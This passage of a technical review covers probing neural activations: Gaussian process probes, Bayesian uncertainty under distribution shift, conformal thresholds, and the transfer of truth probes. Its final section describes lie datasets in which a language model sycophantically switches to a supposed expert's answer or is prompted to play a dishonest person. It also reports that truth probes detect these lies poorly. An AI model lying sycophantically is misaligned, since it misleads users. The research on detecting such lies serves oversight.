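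GPP's AUROC was similar to that of logistic probes and support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, as one would expect from a method that is itself a linear probe. For the colour concepts, GPP and logistic probes needed as few as 10 observations. GPP's advantage is the additional information it gives about uncertainty.

The network trained on colour scored poorly on size and shape. But the network trained on size and shape scored well on colour, although its training labels did not include colour. Wang and colleagues explain that colour is the only cue separating the object from its background, so a network must detect colour to find the shape. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. An untrained network might also preserve differences in colour, and comparing it with the trained one would show how much of the score comes from training.

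### Fuzzy labels and an ensemble of probes

To test the uncertainty measures, Wang and colleagues made the colour concepts fuzzy by randomly changing some positive labels in the observations to negative. A positive stimulus kept its label with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A good probabilistic probe should recover these probabilities.

The researchers compared Gaussian process probes with a bootstrap ensemble of 100 logistic probes. They trained each logistic probe on a new dataset of the original size, drawn at random with replacement from the observations, so some observations appeared several times and others not at all. They used the spread of the 100 predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

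GPP's judged probabilities correlated more strongly with the true percentages than the ensemble's did, at every number of observations. When the true probability was 50%, GPP's predictions gathered around 0.5 as episteme increased, and its alea rose towards the correct value of 0.69. With eight or more observations, the ensemble's predictions for positive stimuli were instead split between the extremes, with about half between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1. Their average was about right, but individual predictions did not reflect how fuzzy the concept was. The ensemble also had higher episteme with two observations than with more, whereas a measure of knowledge should increase with more observations.

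A logistic probe with more dimensions than observations can fit every label, including the ones the researchers changed. Probes trained on overlapping samples then tend to make the same confident mistakes. GPP treats each label as a noisy measurement, so contradictory labels at similar activations pull its prediction towards the middle. Stronger regularisation might make the ensemble's predictions less extreme, so the size of the gap between the ensemble and GPP may depend partly on how the researchers trained the ensemble's probes.

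The ensemble is also weak in directions along which the observations do not vary. All 100 probes usually have zero weight in these directions, so a query can differ from every observation along one of them without making the probes disagree. GPP's prior keeps these weights uncertain, which gives such a query a larger variance.

When positive stimuli kept their labels only 25% of the time, GPP still almost always ranked them above negative ones (AUROC close to 1). Its accuracy against the original labels was only about 50%, because it correctly gave most positive stimuli a less than 50% probability of a positive label. The ensemble estimated fuzziness less well but had higher accuracy, because some of its unjustified extreme predictions happened to match the original labels.

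The fuzziness in this experiment was in the labels, not the networks. Wang and colleagues describe aleatory uncertainty as how fuzzy a concept is "to the model", but high alea can also come from careless labelling, or from activations that omit the concept and are therefore similar for positive and negative stimuli. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) deals with a related difficulty in models that make predictions through named concepts. When the network that produces the representations is frozen, as in probing, the paper estimates aleatory uncertainty from disagreement between human annotators. A probing dataset with one label per stimulus does not record such disagreement.

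### Detecting queries unlike the observations

A probe that measures how much evidence it has about a query could flag out-of-distribution queries. To detect such queries, Wang and colleagues used the variance of the log-odds rather than episteme, because the variance is easier to compute and less sensitive to the prior. They treated queries with a large variance as out-of-distribution.

On 3D Shapes, the detector received 1,024 ordinary images and 1,024 unfamiliar ones. Ten other tasks, such as dog versus snake, cat versus bird and fish versus lizard, used photographs from ImageNet. Each of these tasks had 128 photographs from the two classes and 128 unfamiliar images, with activations from CoCa and from the image classifier ResNet-50. The experiments compared GPP with the bootstrap ensemble and with detectors based on the probe's confidence, the distance to the nearest observations and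 the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from a class average relative to the spread of the class.

GPP performed consistently well, about matching the best competing method on each task. The formula for its variance resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but the Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of how the activations vary in every dimension. That estimate is incomplete when there are fewer observations than dimensions, and Wang and colleagues suggest this may be why the Mahalanobis detector did worse.

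All the unfamiliar images in these tests were uniform random noise, while the familiar ones came from the same classes and the same collection as the observations. Noise is much easier to tell apart from familiar images than the changes of distribution that affect probes in practice. A more realistic test for a dog-versus-snake probe would include drawings of dogs, photographs of horses, or dogs in places where only snakes had appeared. The experiments show that GPP can detect images unlike any photograph, but they give no evidence about these harder cases. They also did not test whether GPP's predictions are correct on the queries it classifies as familiar.

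The variance also depends on the labels, not just the activations. It is 0.89 after two positive labels at the same activation, but 0.31 after one positive and one negative label. A query near the boundary between two classes can therefore seem more familiar than one surrounded by examples of a single class.

A probe can detect that a query is unfamiliar and still answer it incorrectly. Distributionally robust probing, which Wang and colleagues left to future work, would usually aim to perform well even on the worst of a range of possible distributions.

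### Related methods and later use

The most informative later test of the same idea comes from robotics. In *Human-Interpretable Uncertainty Explanations for Point Cloud Registration*, Gaus, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied robots that locate an object by aligning two sets of points in space. When the alignment fails, a Gaussian process classifier uses the activations of a frozen network to identify whether the cause is sensor noise, a bad initial guess of the object's position, or partial overlap between the two sets. Their classifier is similar to GPP but uses a different kernel and approximation.

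On one collection of household objects, the Gaussian process probe's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the distance between a query and the training data, compared with 0.13 for a random forest and about zero for a linear support vector machine. However, the Gaussian process probe was less well calibrated than the support vector machine, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 22 percentage points, compared with 10. A probe's uncertainty can therefore follow distance from the training data even when its probabilities are inaccurate.

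Gaus and colleagues also trained the classifier without examples of partial overlap, then added labels for the stimuli it was most uncertain about. It needed 12 to 20 new labels to reach 90% accuracy on the three public collections, compared with 350 to 550 when the stimuli were chosen at random. On the researchers' own recordings, where accuracy was lower overall, it needed 52 labels to reach 70%, compared with 101. A new cause of failure, such as partial overlap, is a more realistic change than random noise, so these results are better evidence that a Gaussian process can find relevant unfamiliar stimuli. But the researchers had pretrained the underlying network to recognise causes of failure, which probably made the new cause easier to separate from the others.

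Another approach, from *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023), estimates uncertainty for explanations built from many concepts. The paper evaluates its estimates against the error rate of a linear classifier for each concept. A concept that the classifier often gets wrong should have high uncertainty. This external check is useful, but the error rate depends on the stimuli used to measure it.

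Bayesian probes can also estimate the language model's uncertainty, whereas episteme describes the probe's knowledge of a concept. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fits Bayesian linear models that predict each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, and combines the results to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Simpler non-Bayesian versions also did significantly better than using the language model's highest answer probability, so the improvement did not depend entirely on Bayesian inference.

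GPP seems to have had limited direct use. Google Research published the code, including the bootstrap ensemble and the detectors used for comparison. *GPax* is a modified copy of that code for a separate project, assurance-uq.

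## When posterior uncertainty protects a conclusion and when it does not

Wang and colleagues treat stimuli as fixed inputs, so their Gaussian process probe needs no assumption about how often each kind of stimulus occurs. If two conditions hold, a researcher can therefore probe with any stimuli and use the posterior uncertainty to identify the queries about which those stimuli reveal little. If either condition fails, the posterior can be narrow and wrong.

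### Why the stimulus distribution drops out

Let $w$ be the unknown weights of the probe, and let $a_i$ and $y_i$ be the activation and label of observation $i$. If activations occur with frequencies $p(a)$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_i p(a_i)\,p(y_i \mid a_i, w) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_i p(y_i \mid a_i, w).$$

The frequencies do not depend on $w$, so they cancel, as the distribution of the inputs did in the ancillarity argument. A researcher who does not know $p(a)$ therefore gets the same posterior as one who does. The frequencies still cancel if the researcher picks each new stimulus after looking at the earlier labels, because that choice depends on the data and not directly on $w$.

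Posterior uncertainty does not protect a conclusion if a stimulus's own label affects whether the stimulus enters the dataset. Suppose a researcher keeps every positive stimulus and a tenth of the negative ones. A stimulus with a 10% chance of a positive label before this selection has a 53% chance after it, and the posterior describes the stimuli that were kept.

The posterior also stays wide where observations are missing. In linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior with covariance $\Sigma_0$, the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ of the weights satisfies

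$$\Sigma^{-1} = \Sigma_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i a_i a_i^\top,$$

and the variance of the probe's score at a query $a_*$ is $a_*^\top \Sigma\, a_*$. Suppose the prior variance of each weight and the noise variance are both 1, and 1,000 observations vary with variance 1 along one direction and not at all along another. The posterior variance of the weight is 1/1,001 along the first direction and still 1 along the second. If a query moves three units along the first direction, this adds a standard deviation of about 0.1 to its score. Three units along the second direction add a standard deviation of 3.

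If the score is the log-odds of a label and its mean is 3, a probe with no uncertainty gives the label a probability of 95%. Averaging over the posterior lowers this to about 80% if the score's standard deviation is 3, and to about 68% if it is 6. The average stays above 50% because the distribution of the log-odds is symmetric around its positive mean. Posterior uncertainty therefore lowers the probe's confidence on unfamiliar queries without changing which label is more probable. A user can then ignore the probe's answer or collect more labels.

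This protection is exact in the ideal case where the true weights were drawn from the prior. A 90% posterior interval would then contain the true score 90% of the time at every query, for any choice of stimuli and queries, whereas an ordinary held-out test provides no comparable guarantee.

The guarantee requires that the probe's family of functions contain the true relation between activations and labels, and that this relation be the same for the queries as for the observations. The guarantee also depends on the prior. Along a direction in which the stimuli never vary, the posterior is exactly as wide as the prior, so the researcher's choice of prior alone determines how much uncertainty the posterior shows. If the true weight in that direction is 50 and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the posterior is too narrow, even though the data have not narrowed it.

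### How misspecification brings the distribution back

The frequencies cancel from the formula, but each observation still contributes one factor to the product. If 80% of the observations are statements about cities, 80% of the factors are about cities. With $n$ observations drawn from $p(a)$, the logarithm of the product divided by $n$ approaches

$$E_{a \sim p(a)}\big[\,E[\log p(y \mid a, w)]\,\big].$$

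When the model is misspecified, the $w$ that maximises this average depends on $p(a)$, as do the fitted weights of an ordinary logistic probe. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that the posterior then concentrates near the candidate closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-probability lost by using the candidate instead of the true distribution.

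*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows how certain such a posterior can be. In its example, the only two candidates give a positive label a chance of 0.2 and 0.8. Each positive label multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each negative label divides them by 4. If the true chance is 0.6, a typical sample of 100 labels contains 60 positives and 40 negatives. The odds in favour of 0.8 are then $4^{20}$, about a trillion to one, although 0.8 is wrong.

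The example becomes a probing problem if the probe cannot tell apart two kinds of stimulus, one with a 90% chance of a positive label and one with a 30% chance. In an equal mixture, the overall chance of a positive label is 60%, and the posterior concentrates on 0.8. If only a fifth of the stimuli are of the first kind, the overall chance is 42%, and 100 labels would typically favour 0.2 over 0.8 by about four billion to one. Two researchers who collected these two mixtures would reach opposite conclusions, both with near certainty.

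The posterior can also be nearly certain when the data favour neither candidate. If the overall chance is exactly 50%, the two candidates are equally wrong. In about three quarters of samples of 100 labels, random imbalance is still enough to give one candidate a posterior probability of at least 99.6%, although an even split would seem reasonable.

The width of the posterior can be wrong even as a measure of sampling error around the best-fitting value. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that, when the model is misspecified, the posterior covariance need not match the actual variation between samples. The share of 95% intervals that contain the best-fitting value can then be arbitrarily far from 95%.

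A Bayesian regression that assumes equal noise everywhere can understate its uncertainty about a slope. Suppose 90% of the stimuli have the value 0 on a feature, and the model fits them perfectly. The other 10% have the value +1 or −1, and their responses scatter around the line with variance 1. The regression estimates a noise variance of 0.1 and gives the slope a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The slope actually varies between samples with a standard deviation of $3.2/\sqrt{n}$, because all the information about it comes from the noisy stimuli. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the best slope only 46% of the time. If only 1% of the stimuli have nonzero values, the interval contains it about 16% of the time.

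Resampling the data can correct this error. Buja and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that resamples each input together with its response, because it captures the variation that arises when the inputs are random and the model is misspecified. Wang's experiments used this kind of resampling for the ensemble of logistic probes. However, the bootstrap measures variation around the best fit for the distribution the data came from. If the queries come from a different distribution, their best fit may lie far outside the bootstrap's range.

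### Familiar activations with different labels

The second condition can fail even when the probe's family is adequate and the data are plentiful. In the earlier example of a confound, the chance of the concept at one activation was 96% in the observations but 23% in a mixture where the confound and the concept mostly disagreed. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labels at this activation, 960 of them positive. The posterior for the chance of the concept then has a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, but if the queries come from that mixture, the correct value is 73 points away. The calculation correctly gives a small variance because the activation is familiar from the observations.

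The same failure can occur when the rule for labelling stimuli never changes. Write $x$ for a stimulus, such as a sentence or image, and $a$ for its activation. Then

$$p(y = 1 \mid a) = \sum_x p(y = 1 \mid x)\, p(x \mid a),$$

where $p(x \mid a)$ is the share of each stimulus among all those that produce the activation $a$. If every stimulus with the same activation has the same chance of a positive label, the shares do not matter. Otherwise, changing how often the stimuli occur changes the chance of the label at that activation. A covariate shift in the stimuli then becomes a conditional shift in the activations.

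For example, many image networks shrink every picture to a small fixed size, so two pictures that differ only in fine print can produce the same activation. Suppose one kind of picture has a 95% chance of a positive label and another has a 10% chance, and the network gives both the same activation. If the first kind makes up 90% of the pictures with this activation, the chance of a positive label is 86.5%. If it makes up 10%, the chance is 18.5%. A probe receives only the activation, so no probe can detect that the mixture has changed.

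Gaussian process probing assumes that one fixed function gives the probability of a label at each activation. This assumption therefore holds only if the model preserves every distinction between stimuli that matters for the label, or if the mixture of stimuli behind each activation stays the same. A researcher who does not know where the probing data came from can rarely check either condition.

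### Variance measures where the observations are

The regression formula for $\Sigma$ contains the activations but not the labels, so replacing every label with a coin toss would not change the posterior variance at any query if the noise variance stayed the same. In Wang's method the labels have some influence on the variance, but reversing all of them leaves it unchanged. A low variance shows that there are observations similar to the query, but not that the probe fits them.

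Researchers often estimate the noise variance from the data, and a poor fit makes that estimate larger. This widens the predictive intervals by a similar amount everywhere, so it does not show where the fit is poor. Researchers can check for this directly by comparing predictions with held-out labels separately for each kind of stimulus, but only for kinds present in the dataset.

The kernel determines what counts as similar. A linear kernel allows confident extrapolation along any direction in which the observations vary. With the 1,000 observations described earlier, a query ten standard deviations out along the well-covered direction has a score with a standard deviation of only 0.32. If the true relation bends anywhere before that point, the prediction may be wrong by much more. A radial kernel, such as

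$$k(a, a') = v\, e^{-\lVert a - a' \rVert^2 / 2\ell^2},$$

makes similarity fall with distance. At a distance of $3\ell$ from an observation, the covariance is about 1% of its maximum, so a query that far from every observation has nearly the full prior variance. This kernel can also fit curves, which reduces the risk of misspecification.

The drawback is that points in thousands of dimensions tend to be far apart, so a small $\ell$ makes the probe highly uncertain about almost every query, including new draws from the original source. Increasing $\ell$ makes it behave more like a simple parametric probe. A radial kernel also doesn't address confounds or stimuli that share an activation.

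### Bayesian neural networks on corrupted images

Bayesian averaging can make predictions worse under covariate shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tested neural networks that average their predictions over many draws from the posterior, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. On ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the averaged network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single fitted network. On heavily pixelated photographs, the averaged network was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single network.

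The explanation concerns directions in which the training inputs do not vary. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (value 0). The weights on those pixels have no effect on the training predictions, so their posterior equals their prior. A single fit with a penalty on large weights sets these weights to zero. The Bayesian average instead includes networks in which they are random, so noise in the corners of a test image reaches the rest of the network.

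The same reasoning applies to any combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which MNIST images vary least, the Bayesian average lost accuracy, while the single fit's accuracy barely changed. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

They also tested a mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent. The table gives accuracy on MNIST digits for one small network.

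| Method | Clean digits | Gaussian noise | Changed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fit | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| Mean-field approximation | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% |
| Accurate posterior sampling | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% |

The more accurate posterior approximation did worse on both kinds of corruption. A mean-field posterior usually cannot be wide along one combination of weights while staying narrow along the others, so it includes fewer of the harmful random weights. Ensembles of separately trained networks also avoided most of the damage, because each member is close to a single penalised fit.

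Here the posterior fails to narrow at all along some directions, and the resulting spread worsens the prediction averaged over the posterior. This differs from misspecification, where the posterior narrows around a wrong answer. The model could represent a good solution, since the single fit was one.

A spread of weights changes the average prediction only if the model is nonlinear in its weights. Suppose an input moves five units along an unused direction whose weight $w$ has a standard normal distribution, and the rest of the input contributes a value of 1. The average of $1 + 5w$ is still 1, because positive and negative values of $w$ cancel. But a typical neuron outputs the larger of this sum and zero, so negative sums no longer offset positive ones. Its average output is about 2.5, and later layers receive values unlike any in training.

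Izmailov and colleagues therefore state that models linear in their parameters, including Gaussian process regression, typically avoid this problem. Such a model's average prediction is the same as the prediction of its single best fit, and only the uncertainty grows. This is the desired behaviour for a linear probe.

A nonlinear Bayesian probe, such as a small neural network trained on activations, has no such protection. The problem is more likely with probing data, which often contain fewer stimuli than dimensions. Izmailov and colleagues also found that Bayesian networks could do worse than a single fit when the training set was very small. Replacing the posterior with one penalised fit restores the accuracy but removes the warning, because a probe with zero weight on a direction gives the same output however far a query moves along it.

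Changing the prior partly repaired the Bayesian networks. The new prior gives little variance to weights along directions where the training inputs vary little, and it raised one convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. The same prior would be harmful in a linear probe that has to detect unfamiliar queries. If the prior variance along an unused direction is 0.0001 instead of 1, the probe's output for a query three units out in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 3, which is too small to mark the query as unfamiliar.

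### Explanations that change less between datasets

The strongest evidence that modelling uncertainty can help when the probing dataset changes comes from explanations of image classifiers. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues propose U-ACE, an estimator that explains a class by predicting the network's score for that class from a list of concepts. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase matches an image, instead of human labels.

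For concept $k$ and a given image, let $\cos\theta_k$ be CLIP's similarity between the phrase and the image. Let $\cos\alpha_k$ measure how closely a linear function of the network's own activations can reproduce these similarities across the dataset. U-ACE estimates the strength of the concept in the image, and the error of that estimate, as

$$m_k = \cos\theta_k \cos\alpha_k, \qquad s_k = \sin\theta_k \sin\alpha_k.$$

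These are the midpoint and half-width of the range between $\cos(\theta_k + \alpha_k)$ and $\cos(\theta_k - \alpha_k)$. If the activations reproduce CLIP's similarities perfectly, $\alpha_k = 0$ and there is no error. If the activations contain no information about the concept, the estimated strength is close to zero and the error is large.

U-ACE then fits a Bayesian linear regression to the class score. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the average of $s_k$ over the images. The prior for the concept's weight is normal with mean 0 and variance $\lambda/\epsilon_k^2$, so doubling the error reduces the prior variance to a quarter. The posterior is normal with

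$$\mu = \beta\,\Sigma\, C Y, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \beta\, C C^\top + \lambda^{-1}\operatorname{diag}(\epsilon_1^2, \ldots, \epsilon_K^2),$$

where $C$ contains the estimated strengths of all $K$ concepts in all images, $Y$ contains the class scores and $1/\beta$ is the noise variance. U-ACE ranks concepts by the posterior mean divided by the posterior standard deviation.

The prior matters most when the concepts are nearly irrelevant. Suppose the class score depends on one feature, $u$, and the list contains only two concepts, one made of 2% $u$ and 98% another feature, $v$, and the other of 1% $u$ and 99% $v$. Ordinary regression can reproduce the score exactly by giving the concepts weights of 99 and −98, which makes both look very important. A small error in either concept would change these weights drastically. Piratla and colleagues prove that U-ACE gives both concepts weights near zero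 in this situation.

They then repeated the comparison between ADE20k and Pascal with a ResNet-18 that classifies 50 kinds of scene, using about 730 concepts. For each method, they divided each concept's importance rank by the number of concepts and measured how much the result changed when they swapped the datasets. The average change was 0.19 for U-ACE, 0.32 and 0.33 for two other methods that use CLIP, and 0.41 for TCAV. This is about 140 places in the ranking for U-ACE and 230 to 300 for the others. Two unrelated rankings would differ by 0.33 on average over all concepts, and by up to 0.5 for concepts at the top of one of them. The experiment averaged only over concepts with nonzero importance, so the other methods' rankings changed about as much as unrelated rankings would differ.

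The improvement is large, but part of it comes from leaving concepts out. Piratla and colleagues explain that U-ACE gives near-zero importance to concepts that are rare in, or missing from, the probing dataset. If a concept is common in ADE20k but absent from Pascal, the Pascal explanation omits it rather than giving it an unreliable value. This makes the two explanations more alike without providing information about the concept. A low rank does not show that the network ignores a concept, because dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives unimportant and unmeasured concepts similar scores. Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately would avoid this confusion.

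A stable explanation can also be wrong. Piratla and colleagues used explanations fitted to human labels as their reference, and those changed by 0.41 between the datasets, as much as TCAV's did. A more direct test of correctness used an object classifier and 40 classes with a known accidental cue, such as a door in pictures of doormats. For 36 of these classes, U-ACE ranked the cue among the 50 most important concepts from a list of 2,020 words. The other two CLIP-based methods did so for 31 and 29. This is better evidence that U-ACE's rankings reflect what the network uses. However, U-ACE still depends on CLIP, and its error estimates do not include the concepts that CLIP recognises poorly.

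### Comparing representations by Bayesian evidence

A Bayesian probe can also help a researcher choose between representations. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, compare them by the evidence, the probability that a probe gives to the observed labels before it has learned from any of them:

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_n, P) = \int p(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_n, w)\; p(w \mid P)\, dw,$$

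where $P$ specifies the type of probe and its prior. Like the description-length score discussed earlier, the evidence rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. For each representation, Immer and colleagues select the probe with the highest evidence, which may be linear or have one or two hidden layers.

Across 28 language tasks, the method never gave random vectors higher evidence than a trained representation, whereas accuracy comparisons had sometimes favoured random vectors. This is limited reassurance, because these random vectors contained either nothing about the word or only its identity. Earlier probing research used a harder comparison, a copy of a language model with random weights, which also preserves some information about neighbouring words. On word-level and grammatical tasks, the best probe for a trained representation was usually nonlinear. FastText, an older method that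 gives each word one fixed vector, had higher evidence than BERT for predicting verb tense.

The evidence has the same dependence on the dataset as other probe scores. By the chain rule of probability,

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_n) = p(y_1)\, p(y_2 \mid y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}),$$

with the activations left out of the notation. The evidence is therefore high when a probe trained on part of the dataset predicts the rest well, and Immer and colleagues assume that all observations are independent draws from one distribution.

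The comparison can therefore favour a representation that contains only a confound. In the earlier example, a confound $s$ agrees with the concept in 90% of observations, and the noisy feature $a_1$ represents the concept itself. With plenty of data, a representation containing only $s$ has an average log loss of about 0.325 per label, compared with 0.356 for one containing only $a_1$. Over 1,000 observations, the evidence favours the confound-only representation by a factor of about $e^{31}$, or more than ten trillion. Yet that representation is useless on queries where the confound is unrelated to the concept, while the other is still 84% accurate.

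### Tests on more realistic shifts

Recent experiments have moved beyond the noise images in Wang's tests, but many Bayesian probes are still tested only on new examples from the same source as their training data. For example, the main experiment in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* used parts of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, for both training and testing. Its results don't show how the Bayesian models would behave on another kind of question.

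*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) used a harder test of detection. It trained probes on frozen activations from DINOv3, an image model, to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers or, in a harder version, photographs from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10. The Bayesian probe's probabilities become less confident as the posterior variance at a query grows, and the paper reports that this probe detected unfamiliar images better.

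Good calibration on familiar data did not predict this. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100's own classes, the same method had the highest log loss of the three tested (0.203, compared with 0.188 and 0.193). Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found a similar gap when comparing probe designs for estimating a language model's uncertainty. Structured and compressed features were more robust to distribution shift, so performance on the original domain was not enough to choose a design.

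Conformal prediction, by contrast, does not require a correct model. Suppose a probe scores a language model's answers, and a user wants to accept at most 30% of the incorrect ones. The researcher sets aside 99 incorrect answers, uses their 70th lowest score as the threshold, and accepts only answers that score above it. If a new incorrect answer comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps between and around the sorted scores. Thirty of those gaps are above the threshold, so the probability of accepting the answer is 30%, even if the probe is misspecified.

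The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new answer could have been any member of the same sample. A conformal threshold is valid for any model if the queries come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A Bayesian posterior is valid for any choice of stimuli if the model is correct. Neither guarantee applies when the model is wrong and the distribution changes.

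Some methods relax the conformal requirement by assuming a limited kind of shift. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles queries that contain known groups in new proportions. It trains a classifier to recognise the groups and proves that the guarantee holds if this classifier is suitably calibrated. In the paper's experiments on detecting false statements by language models, ordinary conformal prediction met the target on average but varied more between mixtures than the paper's method did. The guarantee does not cover groups that never appeared in calibration.

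*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses unlabelled queries with provisional labels from the classifier. Coverage is the share of queries for which the predicted set of labels includes the right one. The paper's lower bound on coverage depends on the classifier's original error and the size of the shift. In image experiments, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger label sets.

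Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested how conformal thresholds perform when the task changes. They trained probes on six of seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, then evaluated them on the seventh. The datasets ranged from general knowledge to biology and arithmetic. The thresholds were meant to accept at most 30% of incorrect answers. Recall is the share of correct answers that the probe accepted.

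| Threshold | Incorrect answers accepted, mean | Incorrect answers accepted, 80th percentile | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard conformal threshold met the target on average, but in a fifth of cases the probe accepted 47% or more of the incorrect answers. A good average does not help a user who applies the probe to only one new task. The version designed for several tasks stayed below the target in at least 80% of cases, but it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.

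Azizian and colleagues attribute the lost recall to the probe's direction. A conformal threshold changes how high a score must be for an answer to be accepted, but not the order of the scores. If correct and incorrect answers on a new task have the same distribution of scores, any threshold that rejects 91% of the incorrect answers also rejects 91% of the correct ones.

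## How truth and deception probes transfer to other datasets

Changing a probe's threshold cannot fix a direction that ranks the answers badly on a new task, so the direction itself has to transfer. Studies of language models disagree about how often a truth direction carries over from one dataset to another. Some report a single direction that separates true from false statements in many datasets, while others report that each dataset has its own direction, largely unrelated to the rest.

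### Evidence for one truth direction and for several

Marks and Tegmark found that their probes often worked on datasets they weren't trained on. Garg checked whether wording alone could explain this by testing text-only classifiers on the same transfers. A text classifier trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish-to-English translations was 49% accurate, about the same as guessing. Probes on two LLaMA-2 models were 97% accurate on that transfer, so shared wording can't explain their accuracy.

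Probes transferred poorly between other pairs of datasets. A probe trained on "larger than" statements was 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter model. The text classifier was 0% accurate on this pair, because swapping "larger" for "smaller" in a statement about the same two numbers reverses its label.

A larger comparison from 2024, the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, also supported a single direction. It tested about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, combining eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Recovered accuracy was defined as a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe, a difference of averages trained on questions about encyclopedia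 entries, had an average recovered accuracy of 92.8%.

These percentages overstate how well the probes transfer, because most of the datasets offered one true and one false answer, so guessing is right half the time. If the best probe for a dataset is 62.5% accurate, guessing recovers 80% of its accuracy. When readers raised this problem, the post's author replied that these reference accuracies had seemed sensible, but the post does not list them.

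In the comments, Marks reported that truth probes seemed to transfer better in larger LLaMA-2 models. He also addressed the worry that the probes detect likely statements instead of true ones. Truth probes often worked on negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", even though truth and likelihood are negatively correlated among these statements (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations).

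The main evidence for several directions comes from Azizian and colleagues, whose probes predict whether a model's own answer is correct. For most pairs of their seven tasks, the probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When they trained the probes with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, most pairs had less than 15% overlap in the remaining weights. No weighted sum of the probes from six tasks matched a probe trained on the seventh.

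The studies disagree partly because they looked at different layers. Poulis and colleagues measured two directions in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One separates true from false in affirmative statements but reverses the order in negated ones, and the other works for both. In layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. In layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one. A researcher who probed only layer 7 would therefore have found little sign of a general truth direction, even though it is strong in the middle layers.

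The difficulty of the statements also affects transfer. In layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred to simple statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. But a probe trained on statements that count cities in a list of two reached only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82 on them. The activations for the longer lists contained the answer, so the model's inability to count cannot fully explain the failure.

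### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both sides are partly right, and proposes that a model has many truth directions. Some work for almost every kind of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
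- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as inferences from "if A then B";
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*;
- ethical, where the model calls a described action wrong or not wrong.

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its normal answers. They then asked again, adding a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The honest examples used the same question and expert, but the expert favoured the answer the model had already given.

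In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies.

Probes tested on the domain they were trained on had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. However, the probes trained on kinds of truth reached only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

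Probes may transfer well among the five kinds of truth partly because the datasets were built in similar ways. In four of the datasets, each claim follows the same request for a fact. Gemini 3 Pro, the language model that wrote the claims, produced some of the false ones by inserting "not" into true ones. A probe could rely on either regularity across datasets, much as a probe could use the fiction-game template in Nyoma's *Rift* experiments. The ethical dataset has a different format, so transfer to and from it is harder to explain this way.

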